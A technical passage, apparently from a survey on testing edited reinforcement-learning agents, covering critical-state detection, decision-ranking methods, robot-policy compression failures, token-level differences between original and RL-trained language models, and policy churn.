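
### Reading Q-values from a critic

Many training methods produce a *critic*, a network that estimates Q-values, alongside the policy. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, called a state critical if the best action's Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold:

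$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, used the variance of the Q-values across actions instead, and counted the top tenth of states as critical. In a maze divided by a column of cliffs with a single gap, the variance was highest at the gap. In the video game Breakout, it was high when the agent still had to move its paddle to meet the ball, and low once the paddle was certain to hit it.

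These scores can disagree with the Q-spread. Suppose a state offers ten actions, of which nine lead to success and one to failure. The Q-spread is 1, but the best action is only 0.1 better than the average. If instead one action leads to success and nine to failure, the Q-spread is still 1, but the best action is 0.9 better than the average. The variance is 0.09 in both states. Huang and colleagues' score suits their purpose of finding states where an agent must take one particular action. An editor also needs to find states where only one action leads to failure, because the edit might make the agent choose it.

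An editor who has both the original and the edited agent can skip these scores and compute the Q-gap directly from the critic's Q-values and the two agents' action probabilities. The Q-values should come from the critic as it was before the edit, because the critic often shares layers with the policy and the edit may have changed it too.

This method's main weakness is critic error. A critic learns mostly from actions the agent tried in training, so its estimates may be poor for actions that an edit introduces and the agent hardly ever took. Errors also make some states look critical when they are not. If ten actions are equally good and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 0.15 on average. Karino and colleagues' rule has a similar problem, because it labels a tenth of states critical even in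 a task where no choice matters.

Some agents have no critic at all, including robot policies that only learned to copy demonstrations. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, train one for this purpose. They leave the policy unchanged and train an adversary, a second policy that adds small disturbances to the robot's movements to make it fail. The critic $\bar Q$ learns along with the adversary, and its value is higher the likelier the robot is to fail. The score of a state is the harm from the worst disturbance $\delta$ within a fixed budget $\epsilon$ for each part of the movement:

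$$C(s)=\max_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon_j}\bar Q(s,a+\delta)-\bar Q(s,a)$$

When a simulated robot picked up a hammer, this score peaked just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle. The two older scores did not pick out that phase and peaked while the robot was in contact with objects. Ciftci and colleagues suggest that the older scores depend on accurate Q-values for every possible action, while theirs depends on them only near the actions the robot takes.

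They also used each score to decide how often a new policy should see each state in training. Average success over four tasks was 61.5% with their score, 49.2% with the variance, 46.0% with Huang and colleagues' score and 48.5% with no weighting. This is indirect evidence, since a score could improve training for other reasons. On real robots, the adversary needed 50 practice episodes for one task and 150 for another, which is manageable if the robot can fail safely.

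The score has two limits when used to test an edit. It covers only disturbances within the budget, so it gives no information about an edit that moves the arm much further. The critic also assumes the adversary keeps disturbing the robot afterwards, so the score isn't a Q-gap, which assumes the old agent takes over.

### Why confidence is not importance

Huang and colleagues also proposed a cheaper test that needs only the policy. It labels a state critical if the policy's *entropy* there is low. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

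$$H(s)=-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\ln\pi(a|s)$$

The entropy of the agent's action probabilities in a state is zero if the agent always takes the same action there, and 0.69 nats if it chooses evenly between two. Low entropy can be used to find states where the choice of action matters, on the assumption that the agent will consistently take one action in those states and act more or less at random elsewhere.

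That is reasonable for agents trained to do exactly this. In *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, the agent earns its usual reward plus a bonus of $\alpha H(s)$ at every step. Once such an agent is fully trained, its probabilities follow from its Q-values, which here include future bonuses:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}=\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, two actions with equal Q-values each get a probability of 0.5. If one Q-value is higher by 0.5, that action gets 0.993, so in this case the probabilities reveal the Q-spread.

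Ordinary training has no such bonus to keep the agent undecided between equally good actions. The parcel robot might always walk on the left side of a wide corridor because it did so early in training. Its entropy there would be zero, although the right side is just as good. At a junction it has hardly learned, it might turn left or right with equal probability, so its entropy would be at the maximum even though one turn loses half the parcels.

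Language-model agents show the second pattern. *CARL* (2025), a training method for such agents, is based on the finding that their entropy is clearly higher in critical states, where several actions look plausible and the best one is hard to identify. An editor using the low-entropy rule on these agents would tend to test the wrong states.

Even with maximum-entropy training, Huang and colleagues found the critic more reliable than the entropy, because a policy can earn the entropy bonus without varying its behaviour. For example, if a simulator treats every steering command above 1 as 1, a policy can have high entropy by spreading its commands widely above 1 while always steering fully to one side.

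*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) checked both kinds of shortcut against measured losses. It used the difference between the largest and smallest log probability for one type of agent and the critic's Q-spread for another. Both scores had a noisy relationship with the loss from random actions. In the shooting game Beamrider, the log-probability score just before the agent died was among the top 5% of all values in 47% of games, compared with 22% for the Q-spread. Both figures are well above the 5% expected by chance, but testing only the top 5% of states would have missed more than half of the deaths with either score. The two figures come from different agents, so they don't show which score is better.

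### Trying each action from a saved state

If the simulator can save and restore a state, the editor can measure Q-values there directly:

1. Restore the state and force one action.
2. Let the old agent play on to the end of the episode, and record the return.
3. Repeat this many times and average the returns.
4. Do the same for each of the other actions.

The averages estimate the old agent's Q-values without critic error, but they require many runs. For a task that the agent either passes or fails, the standard error of an average over $m$ runs is at most $0.5/\sqrt m$, or 0.05 for 100 runs. Running each of four actions 100 times in each of 1,000 states takes 400,000 partial episodes.

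Comparing two greedy agents takes much less computation, because the Q-gap is zero wherever they choose the same action. If the agents agree in 98% of the 1,000 states, only 20 states need testing, with two actions each. That takes 4,000 partial episodes. If the agents sample their actions, the editor can run the old agent from each state twice, with the first action drawn once from each agent. The average difference in return estimates the Q-gap. The states should come from the edited agent's runs, because the identity counts that agent's visits.

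Branching is impractical for measuring small losses. Measuring a Q-gap of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.005 can take 20,000 runs per action, yet 50 such gaps in each delivery would add up to losing half the parcels. Paired episodes measure the total loss with less computation, so branching is most useful for finding which decisions caused a loss that paired episodes have already revealed.

Grushin and colleagues worked out how to reduce the amount of simulation needed when rewards are discounted. If the loss is spread evenly over time, stopping each run after $h$ steps misses a share $\gamma^h$ of it. With $\gamma=0.99$, 459 steps are enough to keep that share below 1%. They also added runs in each state only until the 95% margin of error fell to 0.2 points of reward, so states with less variable results needed fewer runs. If the simulator can't restore a state but is deterministic, one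 can reach the state by replaying the episode from the start. The method doesn't work if neither restoring nor exact replay is possible, as with a physical robot.

Their own measure replaces the next $n$ actions with random ones instead of forcing a single action. In Beamrider, one random action rarely did much harm unless the log-probability score was high, but sixteen in a row did noticeable harm even in states with a low score. An edit that changes a habit may also affect many steps in a row, and a test that returns control to the old agent after one step may let it recover. To measure the full loss, the editor also has to measure Q-gaps in the later, worse states that the edited agent reaches.

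Random replacement misses states where the old agent is already making a mistake. If the agent's own choice is fatal, a random action cannot do worse, so the measured loss is zero or negative. The Q-spread is still large in such a state if some other action would have saved the agent. *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) also scores a decision by comparing it with random alternatives, so it has the same problem.

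With a complete model of the task, there is no need to sample episodes. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, compute the best achievable probability of staying safe after each action and rank states by the difference between the highest and lowest of these probabilities. They check what the agent does in the top-ranked states, fix those actions in the model and compute the ranking again. The calculation also assumes the worst action in every unchecked state, so the method can prove an agent safe after checking only some of its decisions. However, few tasks that need a large neural network come with such a model.

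### Replacing actions in random sets of states

In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) adapted a method that programmers use to find bugs. A line of code is suspicious if it runs often in failed tests and seldom in successful ones. Similarly, they replaced some of an agent's decisions with a *default action*, usually repeating the previous action, and recorded which replacements were associated with failure.

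The first time the agent visits a state in a run, the program randomly decides whether to replace its action there, with probability 0.4 for CartPole (a task of balancing a pole on a cart) and 0.2 for the other tasks. That decision holds for the rest of the run. A run passes if its reward reaches a threshold, which Pouget and colleagues chose so that passes and failures were roughly balanced. Computing the ranking took about ten minutes for CartPole, using 5,000 runs, and about half an hour for Atari video games.

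Every state then has four counts. Let $f_d$ and $p_d$ be the numbers of failed and passed runs in which the agent took the default action there, and $f_o$ and $p_o$ the numbers in which it took its own. One of the four scores in the paper, called Tarantula, is

$$\text{score}(s)=\frac{\dfrac{f_d}{f_d+f_o}}{\dfrac{f_d}{f_d+f_o}+\dfrac{p_d}{p_d+p_o}}$$

Suppose the parcel robot passes the junction in 50 failed and 50 successful runs, and took the default action there in 16 of the failures and 4 of the successes. The score is $0.32/(0.32+0.08)=0.8$. If the default action had been equally common in both groups, the score would be 0.5. (Anyone implementing the method should check the direction of the ranking. Read literally, the paper's definitions of the counts would put the most important states last.)

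To test the ranking, Pouget and colleagues let the agent take its own action only in the top-ranked states and the default action everywhere else. They then measured how many states the agent needed to recover 90% of its original performance:

| | States needed, ranked | States needed, random order | Steps with own action, ranked | Steps with own action, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
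| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| Riverraid | 95% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The ranking clearly beat a random order in most tasks. The figures are somewhat inflated because they use whichever of the four scores did best at each point. In Riverraid, the agent needed its own action in nearly every state. In six of the 23 Atari games, the agent never reached 90%, even with its own action restored in every ranked state.

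#### Share of states and share of steps

In Breakout, the agent needed its own action in 10% of states, yet those states made up 54% of its steps. The first figure counts each distinct state once and the second counts every visit, so a few frequently visited states can fill most of a game. In Krull, the agent needed its own action in 75% of states, but they made up only 35% of its steps because it rarely reached many of them.

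Ranking states by how often the agent visits them can look good if one counts states, since a small number of common states covers most of the steps. Pouget and colleagues found that this ranking did much worse when they counted steps. Someone who edits an agent and reports testing "the top 10% of states" should therefore also report how much of the agent's running time those states cover.

#### What misleads the ranking

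The scores depend on the default action. If the default is to repeat the previous action, a state where the parcel robot is walking straight past an open stairwell gets a low score, because continuing straight is correct there. But an edit that made the robot turn into the stairwell would be disastrous. When Pouget and colleagues used a random default action instead, the share of states that the Pong agent needed rose from 21% to 40%, although most games changed much less.

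Pouget and colleagues note that the default can be an entire policy, so the edited agent's policy is a natural choice for judging an edit. Each run would then follow the edited agent in some states and the old agent in the rest. A high score for a state would mean that using the edited agent's action there is associated with failure.

Rare states get unreliable scores because there is little data on them. A state that appears in one run out of a hundred will appear in about 10 of 1,000 runs, and with a replacement rate of 0.2 the agent takes the default action there in only two. In the game Boxing, 75% of the states that the agent visited in the final test had never appeared during the ranking. The agent took the default action in all of them and recovered only 30% of its performance. Grouping similar states helps. Pouget and colleagues did this by shrinking each Atari image to 18 by 14 grey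 pixels, but this can merge two situations that call for different actions.

Changes that do harm only in combination are also hard to find. If two replacements cause a failure only together, then at a replacement rate of 0.2, a run that visits both states contains both replacements just 4% of the time, and each state's score shows a weak effect. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (Levin and Chockler, 2023) therefore looks for groups of states whose replacements are jointly associated with success or failure, and ranks the groups. In the games Bowling and Krull, this method recovered most of the reward with a smaller share of states than ranking states individually. Levin and Chockler suggest that Krull has states that matter little individually but a lot as a group. Results in other games were mixed, and they recommend trying several methods.

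### Learning which moments predict the return

The Deep State Identifier needs no simulator and no record of the agent's actions once someone has collected the episodes. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, train one network, $G$, to predict an episode's return $y$ from its video frames $s$. A second network produces a mask $m$, which gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. They train the mask to minimise

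$$\lambda_1\,\ell\big(G(m\circ s),y\big)+\lambda_2\lVert m\rVert_1-\lambda_3\,\ell\big(G((1-m)\circ s),y\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error, $\circ$ multiplies each frame by its weight, and the $\lambda$s balance the three terms. The first term rewards the mask for keeping frames that are enough to predict the return. The second keeps their number small, and the third rewards it for leaving nothing useful in the rest. In a maze where the agent has to fetch a key and open a locked door, the mask's match with human labels (the F1 score, which is 100% for a perfect match) was 80% with all three terms and 69% with only the first.

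In Pong, disturbing the agent's actions in the 30 top-ranked states lowered its win rate by 78 percentage points. Training the mask on episodes from several agents increased the drop to 86 points. Disturbing the states ranked highest by EDGE, an earlier method that also needs the actions and the policy, lowered the win rate by 65 points.

The results were much worse when Liu and colleagues trained the mask on one agent and used it on others. Disturbing the chosen states lowered the win rate by only 31 to 40 points, while disturbing 30 random states lowered it by 50 to 63. When the training data included several agents, disturbing the chosen states lowered the win rate by 77 to 85 points. An edited agent is probably more like its predecessor than a separately trained agent is, so the mask may work better on it. But an editor who has only the old agent's recordings can't assume this.

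A more basic problem with using the mask to look for damage from an edit is that a frame can predict the return even though no action there could change it. Once the ball has passed the paddle in Pong, the frame predicts the lost point, but no action can prevent it. The mask can also miss a state where the old agent never made a fatal mistake, because the recordings contain no examples of that failure. An edit that introduces the mistake would then do its damage in a state that the mask had marked as unimportant.

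### Why testing only the critical states is not enough

Two agents can act alike in critical states even if one performs far worse overall. Pouget and colleagues compared a strong CartPole agent, which kept the pole up for the full 200 steps, with a weak one that averaged 97. The two agreed on 80% of actions in the top tenth of states by the strong agent's ranking, and on about 64% over all states. If every state counts equally, about 94% of their disagreements were outside the top tenth. Pouget and colleagues suggest that agents learn to make the most important decisions correctly first, so strong and weak agents differ mainly in the others.

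The comparison counts disagreements, not losses, so it doesn't prove that the weak agent lost its reward in the lower-ranked states. The 20% disagreement in the top tenth may have caused much of the loss. One could test this by giving the weak agent the strong agent's actions in only those states and measuring the return. Still, comparing their actions only in the top tenth would have made the agents look considerably more alike than they were.

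Checking critical states can still reveal differences that do not appear in average results. Huang and colleagues trained two driving policies with similar crash rates, one crash per 700 steps and one per 640, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations. They grouped each policy's most critical states into ten clusters and showed people one state from each cluster to avoid repeating the same situation. These people were more inclined to take control from the second policy than from the first. People who saw random states, or a minute of ordinary driving, did not consistently make that distinction.

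An edit can also create new critical states. At the fork in the earlier example, the Q-spread is 0.01 with the old agent's Q-values but 0.90 with the edited agent's, because the edited agent does badly on the right-hand path. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a language model to work out which decisions mattered, similarly found a state that was critical only because of the agent's imperfections. A list of critical states from before the edit may therefore be out of date, so it makes sense to compute the ranking for both agents.

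Definitions of "critical state" also vary. *Critical-State RL* (2026), which is about training language-model agents to use tools, counts a state as critical only if the decision made there can be graded within a few turns. That definition is useful for training, but it would exclude a state where the effect of a bad decision appears only at the end of a long episode.

An editor can use a ranking without relying on it completely. Suppose there are 1,000 recorded states from the edited agent's runs. The editor measures the Q-gap in all of the top 100 and in a random 90 of the other 900, and counts each of those 90 results ten times. The extra weight makes up for the untested states, so the estimated total is right on average however bad the ranking is. A bad ranking only makes the estimate less precise. For example, if all the harm outside the top 100 comes from a single state, the test will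 miss that harm nine times in ten and otherwise overstate it tenfold.

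## Changes that looked small state by state and broke the task

An agent can score almost perfectly in an offline check and then fail every episode. One possible cause is a changed action in a critical state, where a single decision settles the outcome. Another is that small, individually harmless errors accumulate. The recorded states may also leave out situations the edited agent reaches. This happens at the fork, where it mostly takes a path the old agent hardly ever took.

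Small errors can add up until the agent reaches a state that its recordings don't cover. If an edit makes the parcel robot drift 2 mm to the left at every step, the robot will reach the wall after a few hundred steps, and recordings of the old robot contain no examples of how to get away from a wall.

### A robot arm that grasped but never delivered

Jia compressed a robot policy called Octo by keeping 8 of its 12 layers. The same tests apply here, although compression, like quantization, isn't an edit. Jia then trained the smaller network to reproduce the original's internal activations and to predict recorded robot actions. The change was mild, since the smaller network had 86% of the original's parameters and ran about 8% faster.

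In the offline check, Jia tested both networks on 600 recordings held back from the training datasets. The student predicted the gripper command 0.996 times as accurately as the teacher, and the ratio of their errors in the direction of movement was 1.000. On recordings from outside the training data, of a robot opening a fridge, the student's direction error was 13.3°, slightly lower than the teacher's 14.2°.

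In the closed-loop test, a simulated robot arm had to put an aubergine in a basket. The teacher succeeded in 40 of 72 episodes and the student in none. For 24 of the starts, Jia also recorded how far each policy got:

| Episodes out of 24 | Moved the aubergine | Grasped it | Held it for at least 5 steps | Put it in the basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 20 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Student | 18 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

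The student was worse at grasping, but whenever it did grasp the aubergine, it held on for at least five steps. The teacher held the aubergine in 19 episodes and delivered it in 15 of them. At that rate, the student would have delivered it about nine times.

The offline scores could miss this for several reasons. They measure how well each policy predicts the recorded actions, not how closely the two policies agree. If both predict the gripper command correctly in 90% of frames, they may still disagree in up to 20%. The scores are also averages over whole recordings, so a fault in one stage of a task has little effect on them. None of the recordings came from the simulator, so the check didn't cover the states that either the student or the teacher reached in the closed-loop test.

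To locate the fault, Jia compared the two policies' height commands from four starts where both had failed. The student's commands averaged 6.7 mm lower per step than the teacher's over the whole episode and 10.3 mm lower in the last third, which adds up to about 41 cm of commanded movement over those last 40 steps. This is consistent with the student not lifting the aubergine high enough to carry it to the basket. The evidence is thin because the student grasped the aubergine in only two of the four episodes, and the two policies may have been in different states by then.

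#### Four remedies that failed and one that worked

The height error was a symptom of a wider fault, since correcting the height did not repair the student. Jia added between 2 and 20 mm to every height command, and the student never succeeded more than once in 36 episodes. Another attempt set a lower limit on the height command from the moment the policy first tried to close the gripper. The robot still grasped the aubergine about as often, but its arm moved further sideways, and it succeeded in at most 2 of 36 episodes, no more than without the limit.

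After another 5,000 steps of training on the same data, the student failed all 24 episodes. Jia then added more recordings from a dataset that covers this kind of task, which brought the student's action statistics closer to the teacher's. The gap in how often the two policies closed the gripper shrank from 16.1 to 6.5 percentage points, and the gap in rotation fell by more than a third. The student still put nothing in the basket in 24 episodes. These statistics pool all states, so they can match the teacher's even when the robot closes its gripper at the wrong moments.

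Training on the teacher's own runs in the simulator did work. Jia recorded 324 successful runs and used them for half of the training data. The student then succeeded in 18 of 36 episodes with starting positions that weren't in the recordings, and the teacher succeeded in 17, so eight layers are enough for this task. A control run with the same settings but without the recordings never succeeded in more than one of 36 episodes. In the four diagnostic episodes, the average height difference fell below 1 mm.

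Jia attributes the failure to a lack of training on the states that the student reaches when it runs. The result is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the recordings changed several things at once. They introduced the simulator's images and the teacher's actions as targets, and they came only from successful runs. They also contain states that the teacher reached, which may not be the ones where the student went wrong.

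This was one policy on one task, but other robot policies have failed in a similar way. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025) examined pruning, which sets a share of a network's weights to zero. Pruning half the weights of the language model LLaMA-2-70B lowered its average accuracy on a set of benchmarks by only 2.9% with one method and 7.1% with another. Pruning VLA policies brought their success rates close to zero and increased safety violations. One reason may be that a robot's mistakes, unlike wrong answers on a benchmark, affect the situations it faces next.

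### The same repair in different parts of a policy

Abbas and Seraj compared several versions of their repair for π0.5, the policy that let go of a cube too early. One part of the policy processes the camera images and the instruction, another generates movements, and an output layer converts the result into commands for the arm and gripper. Their main edit, which raised successes from 27 to 106 out of 128, was in the part that processes the instruction. They also built the repair into the other parts, using the same six recorded mistakes, and tested all versions on 64 new starts. The table also includes an output-layer edit that the language model Claude Opus designed independently, which takes effect only in states that resemble an early release.

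| Location of the edit | Early releases left, of 21 | Episodes whose first plan closes the gripper | Cube placed in the bowl, of 64 | Task completed, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21 | 2% | 17 | 5 |
| Instruction part | 0 | 2% | 60 | 55 |
| Instruction part, smaller edit | 2 | 2% | 50 | 41 |
| Instruction and movement parts | 0 | 2% | 56 | 43 |
| Movement part | 1 | 52% | 27 | 20 |
| Output layer | 2 | 94% | 0 | 0 |
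| Output layer, selected states only | 0 | 9% | 40 | 30 |

The number of early releases remaining after an edit is a poor guide to how often the agent completes the task. Two edits each left two of the 21 early releases, but the agent completed the task 41 times with one edit and never with the other. Three edits removed all 21, and the agent completed the task 55, 43 and 30 times with them.

The output-layer edit that failed every time is the smallest change to that layer that reproduces the desired output at the six recorded moments. On the network's internal scale, it pushed the gripper towards closing by 1.09 at the early releases and by almost the same amount, 1.10, as the arm approached the banana, when the gripper should be open. The version limited to selected states pushed it by 1.46 at the early releases and by 0.15 during the approach.

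Replaying the 21 early releases could not reveal this failure, because the robot is already holding the cube in all of them. The drop from five successes to none is weak evidence of harm by itself ($p=0.06$), but the gripper was closing at the start of 94% of episodes, which is almost certainly what went wrong.

A wider offline check did reveal the problem. When Abbas and Seraj replayed seven recorded approaches to the banana, the agent with the output-layer edit closed the gripper in six. But the check could not rank the better edits. The three that removed all the early releases also left every recorded decision about carrying the cube or fetching the banana unchanged, though their results ranged from 30 to 55.

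The combined edit, which changed both the instruction and movement parts, matched the clearer instruction most closely offline but did worse in closed loop than the edit to the instruction part alone ($p=0.017$). At the six recorded moments, the combined edit reproduced 99–105% of the change that the clearer wording caused in the movement part's activations, compared with 104–114% for the instruction-only edit. The two edits placed the cube about equally often. In episodes where the cube was placed, the combined edit completed the banana step 77% of the time, compared with 92% for the instruction-only edit. None of the six recorded moments came from the banana step.

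### A few words that decide the answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so it is an agent in the sense used here. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the probability the model gives each possible next token. Adding the chosen token to the text produces the next state, so changing an early token changes every state after it. On a maths problem, the return is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

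In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team compared the language model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. One was trained with SimpleRL, a method that keeps the model close to the original, and the other with DAPO, which allows larger changes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Yet on the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, SimpleRL raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 26%, and DAPO raised it to 45%.

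#### Swapping tokens in both directions

To find out how much the remaining positions matter, the team had an original and a trained model write answers together. In the forward experiment, the original model writes until the divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token exceeds a threshold, set between 0.03 and 0.1 for these models. The trained model then chooses that token, and the original model continues from there. The reverse experiment swaps the two models' roles.

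| Problems and training method | Who writes | Tokens changed per answer | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Original | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| | Trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Original | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Original | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
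| | Trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Original | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| | Trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

The counts exclude swaps where both models chose the same token. The reverse experiment is closer to editing a working agent. With SimpleRL, changing about 30 tokens per answer erased the whole benefit of training, and most of the replacements were plausible in context.

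The similar accuracy is less surprising than how few swaps were needed, because it follows partly from the design. The mixed writer uses the other model's choice wherever the two models differ noticeably, and elsewhere the models hardly differ, so it behaves much like the other model throughout. For a version of the experiment that uses KL divergence, the paper proves that the divergence between the mixed writer and the other model over a whole answer is at most the threshold times the average number of positions without a swap. With a threshold of 0.03 and 1,000 such positions, the limit is 30, which is too large to guarantee similar accuracy.

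*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and trained models when both always chose their most likely token, and found that their choices differed at only 1.0–4.1% of positions. Substituting the trained model's token at each of these positions reproduced its accuracy exactly, as expected, because the resulting text is essentially the trained model's own. A control experiment is more informative because it shows that the gain depended on the particular tokens, not just on making a change at those positions. Inserting a random token from the original model's top 20 instead gave answers no better than the original model's.

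Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this with a smaller model that samples its tokens at random. Training had raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Giving the original model the trained model's top choice wherever their top choices differed, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%. When they kept the borrowed first word but used the *original* model's top choice at the other positions where the models differed, accuracy was only 14.7%. An offline check would show the original and trained models agreeing on about 96% of top choices, even though the trained model solves nearly twice as many problems.

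#### How one word changes the rest of the answer

The original model still wrote 96% of the tokens in the mixed answers, but their average length rose from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504. The original model continues from text that includes the borrowed tokens, so each one can influence everything after it. The trained model usually opens with "Alright", and making the original model start with that word raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. The size of that effect is uncertain, because starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and repeated runs of the original model ranged from 8.2% to 10.3%.

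A word that is useful where the trained model would choose it can also do a lot of damage when inserted elsewhere. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, often before checking its work. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried a rule that made the original model write "Wait" whenever it was about to start a new section after a formula. Accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening lowered accuracy to 0.3%, although "Alright" alone had helped.

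*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports a similar effect. A model with 0.6 billion parameters recovered most of the reasoning ability of one with 8 billion when the larger model intervened at 8% of the tokens.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, slightly altered the images that agents received in five Atari games so that the agents would take their least preferred action. They did this only when an agent strongly preferred one action over another. On average, altering the images at a quarter of the time steps reduced the agents' reward as much as altering them at every step. In Pong, a wrong move lost the point when the ball was close to the paddle but made no difference when it was far away.

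### Telling the causes apart

An editor can look for a critical state by letting the old agent make one decision in an episode that the edited agent otherwise plays. If this restores most of the return, the decision was critical. For robots, the moments when the gripper grasps or releases an object are good candidates. *Saliency-Aware Quantized Imitation Learning for Efficient Robotic Control* (2025) gives such moments extra weight when training a compressed policy. It finds them by measuring how much the action changes when part of the image changes.

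If small errors accumulate, correcting a single decision achieves little. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step gets through 120 steps only 30% of the time. Errors can also add up when no single action looks like a mistake. Jia also applied the fixed height corrections to the healthy teacher. Its successes fell from 19 of 36 without a correction to 8 with 4 mm per step and to none with 8 mm, where the arm could no longer grasp the aubergine. Each correction changes the action by the same amount in every state, so the mean, 95th percentile and maximum change are all equal and can't be used to find a state where something went wrong.

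The token swaps fall between these two cases. When the Qwen team allowed only the first few swaps and let one model finish the answer alone, accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew. Dozens of tokens each contributed a noticeable part of the gain.

To check for missing test states, the editor can compare the two agents on states from the edited agent's own runs. If they diverge much more there than on the recordings, the recordings left out something important. The Qwen team had already measured divergence on text the trained models wrote, so the small share of positions with a clear difference can't be the result of testing only on the original model's text.

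This comparison will miss the loss if the two agents act alike in a new situation only because neither can handle it. With Jia's robot, one could hand control to the teacher as soon as the student is holding the aubergine. If the teacher then delivers it as often as usual, the fault lies in how the student carries it. If the teacher fails too, the student's earlier movements have left the arm or the aubergine in a position from which neither policy can finish the task.

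## Changes that were large state by state and left the return alone

Edit B, which reversed the agent's usual action in 19 of 20 states without lowering its return, is an invented example. Real agents often change in similar ways, because ordinary training keeps altering their actions long after their returns have levelled off.

### How much one training update changes

Schaul and colleagues call this *policy churn*. They measured it in agents that estimate a Q-value for every action and take the action with the highest one. Such an agent keeps two copies of its network. One learns continuously, while the other stays fixed for hundreds or thousands of updates and then copies the first one's weights. Schaul and colleagues compared the two networks' top actions when they were exactly one update apart, just after the weights were copied, using states from the agent's stored experience.

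In DoubleDQN, a standard agent for Atari video games, one update changed the action the agent ranked highest in about 10% of states, although the update used only 32 recorded steps. Training takes about ten million updates, so the top action in an average state changes around a million times. Late in training, when the score had leveled off, each update still changed the top action in about 5% of states, even in Pong, where the agent was arguably playing perfectly.

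Few practitioners expected changes this large. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them, including three of the inventors of DQN (the agent that DoubleDQN improves on), how many updates it takes to change the top action in 10% of states. Their answers ranged from one to a million, with a median of 1,000, but the measured number was one.

In R2D2, a larger agent with a memory, the share of states where two versions of the agent chose different actions grew quickly with the number of updates between them, then levelled off, usually at 20–60%. Versions 100 updates apart differed only slightly more than versions 20 updates apart. This would make sense if the action kept switching back and forth in the same states and stayed the same in the rest.

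### Where the changes happen

One likely reason for the switching is a small *action gap*, the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values in a state. When two actions are nearly tied, a tiny shift in the network's estimates can swap them. Schaul and colleagues tested this with Advantage Learning, a training method that widens the gaps by lowering the values of all but the best action, and found that it reduced the switching substantially.

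The clearest evidence comes from Catch, a toy game in which a paddle must be under a falling ball when it lands. The game is small enough to compute the true Q-values. Once the agent had learned to play perfectly, most of the remaining action changes happened while the ball was still high up and the exact move mattered little. When the ball was diagonally above the paddle and the agent had to move the right way, its action rarely changed.

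The evidence for Atari is less direct. Many of the 18 joystick actions do the same thing in a particular game, but most of the churn was between actions with different effects. Even when Schaul and colleagues gave the agent three copies of every action, the swaps did not concentrate among the copies. Actions with different effects can still be equally good, as moving up and moving down in Pong may be while the ball is far away. The steady scores suggest that this was often the case, but this is an inference because the true Q-values are unknown.

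### What this means for an edit that changed 5% of actions

Suppose an edit changes the top action in 5% of states outside its target. This is weak evidence either that the edit stayed local or that it damaged the agent, because a single update late in training changes the top action as often in a healthy Atari agent.

The comparison doesn't show that the edit is as harmless as a training update. In Catch, the late changes fell mostly in states where the choice of action didn't matter, but an edit might change the same number of actions in the states where it matters most. Training also corrects its own mistakes, because the agent acts on each change and learns from what happens. An edited agent that gets no further training can't recover from a bad change this way. Schaul and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a copy of a good agent kept training without playing any games itself,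 and it could collapse even though it was learning from the good agent's games.

The baseline also depends on the agent. In a preliminary test on another type of agent, churn fell to zero by the end of training because the updates had shrunk to zero. For that agent, a 5% change would be far larger than any change from its last updates. An editor who has saved an agent's last few versions can measure the baseline by comparing their actions on the states used to test the edit. If those versions earn the same return but act differently in 5% of states, a 5% difference after an edit is unremarkable, though it still matters which states changed.

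Low churn does not mean that training is going well. In the game Freeway, one of three training runs reached a high score, while the other two collapsed to zero and had much less churn than the successful run.

### When reducing the changes helped

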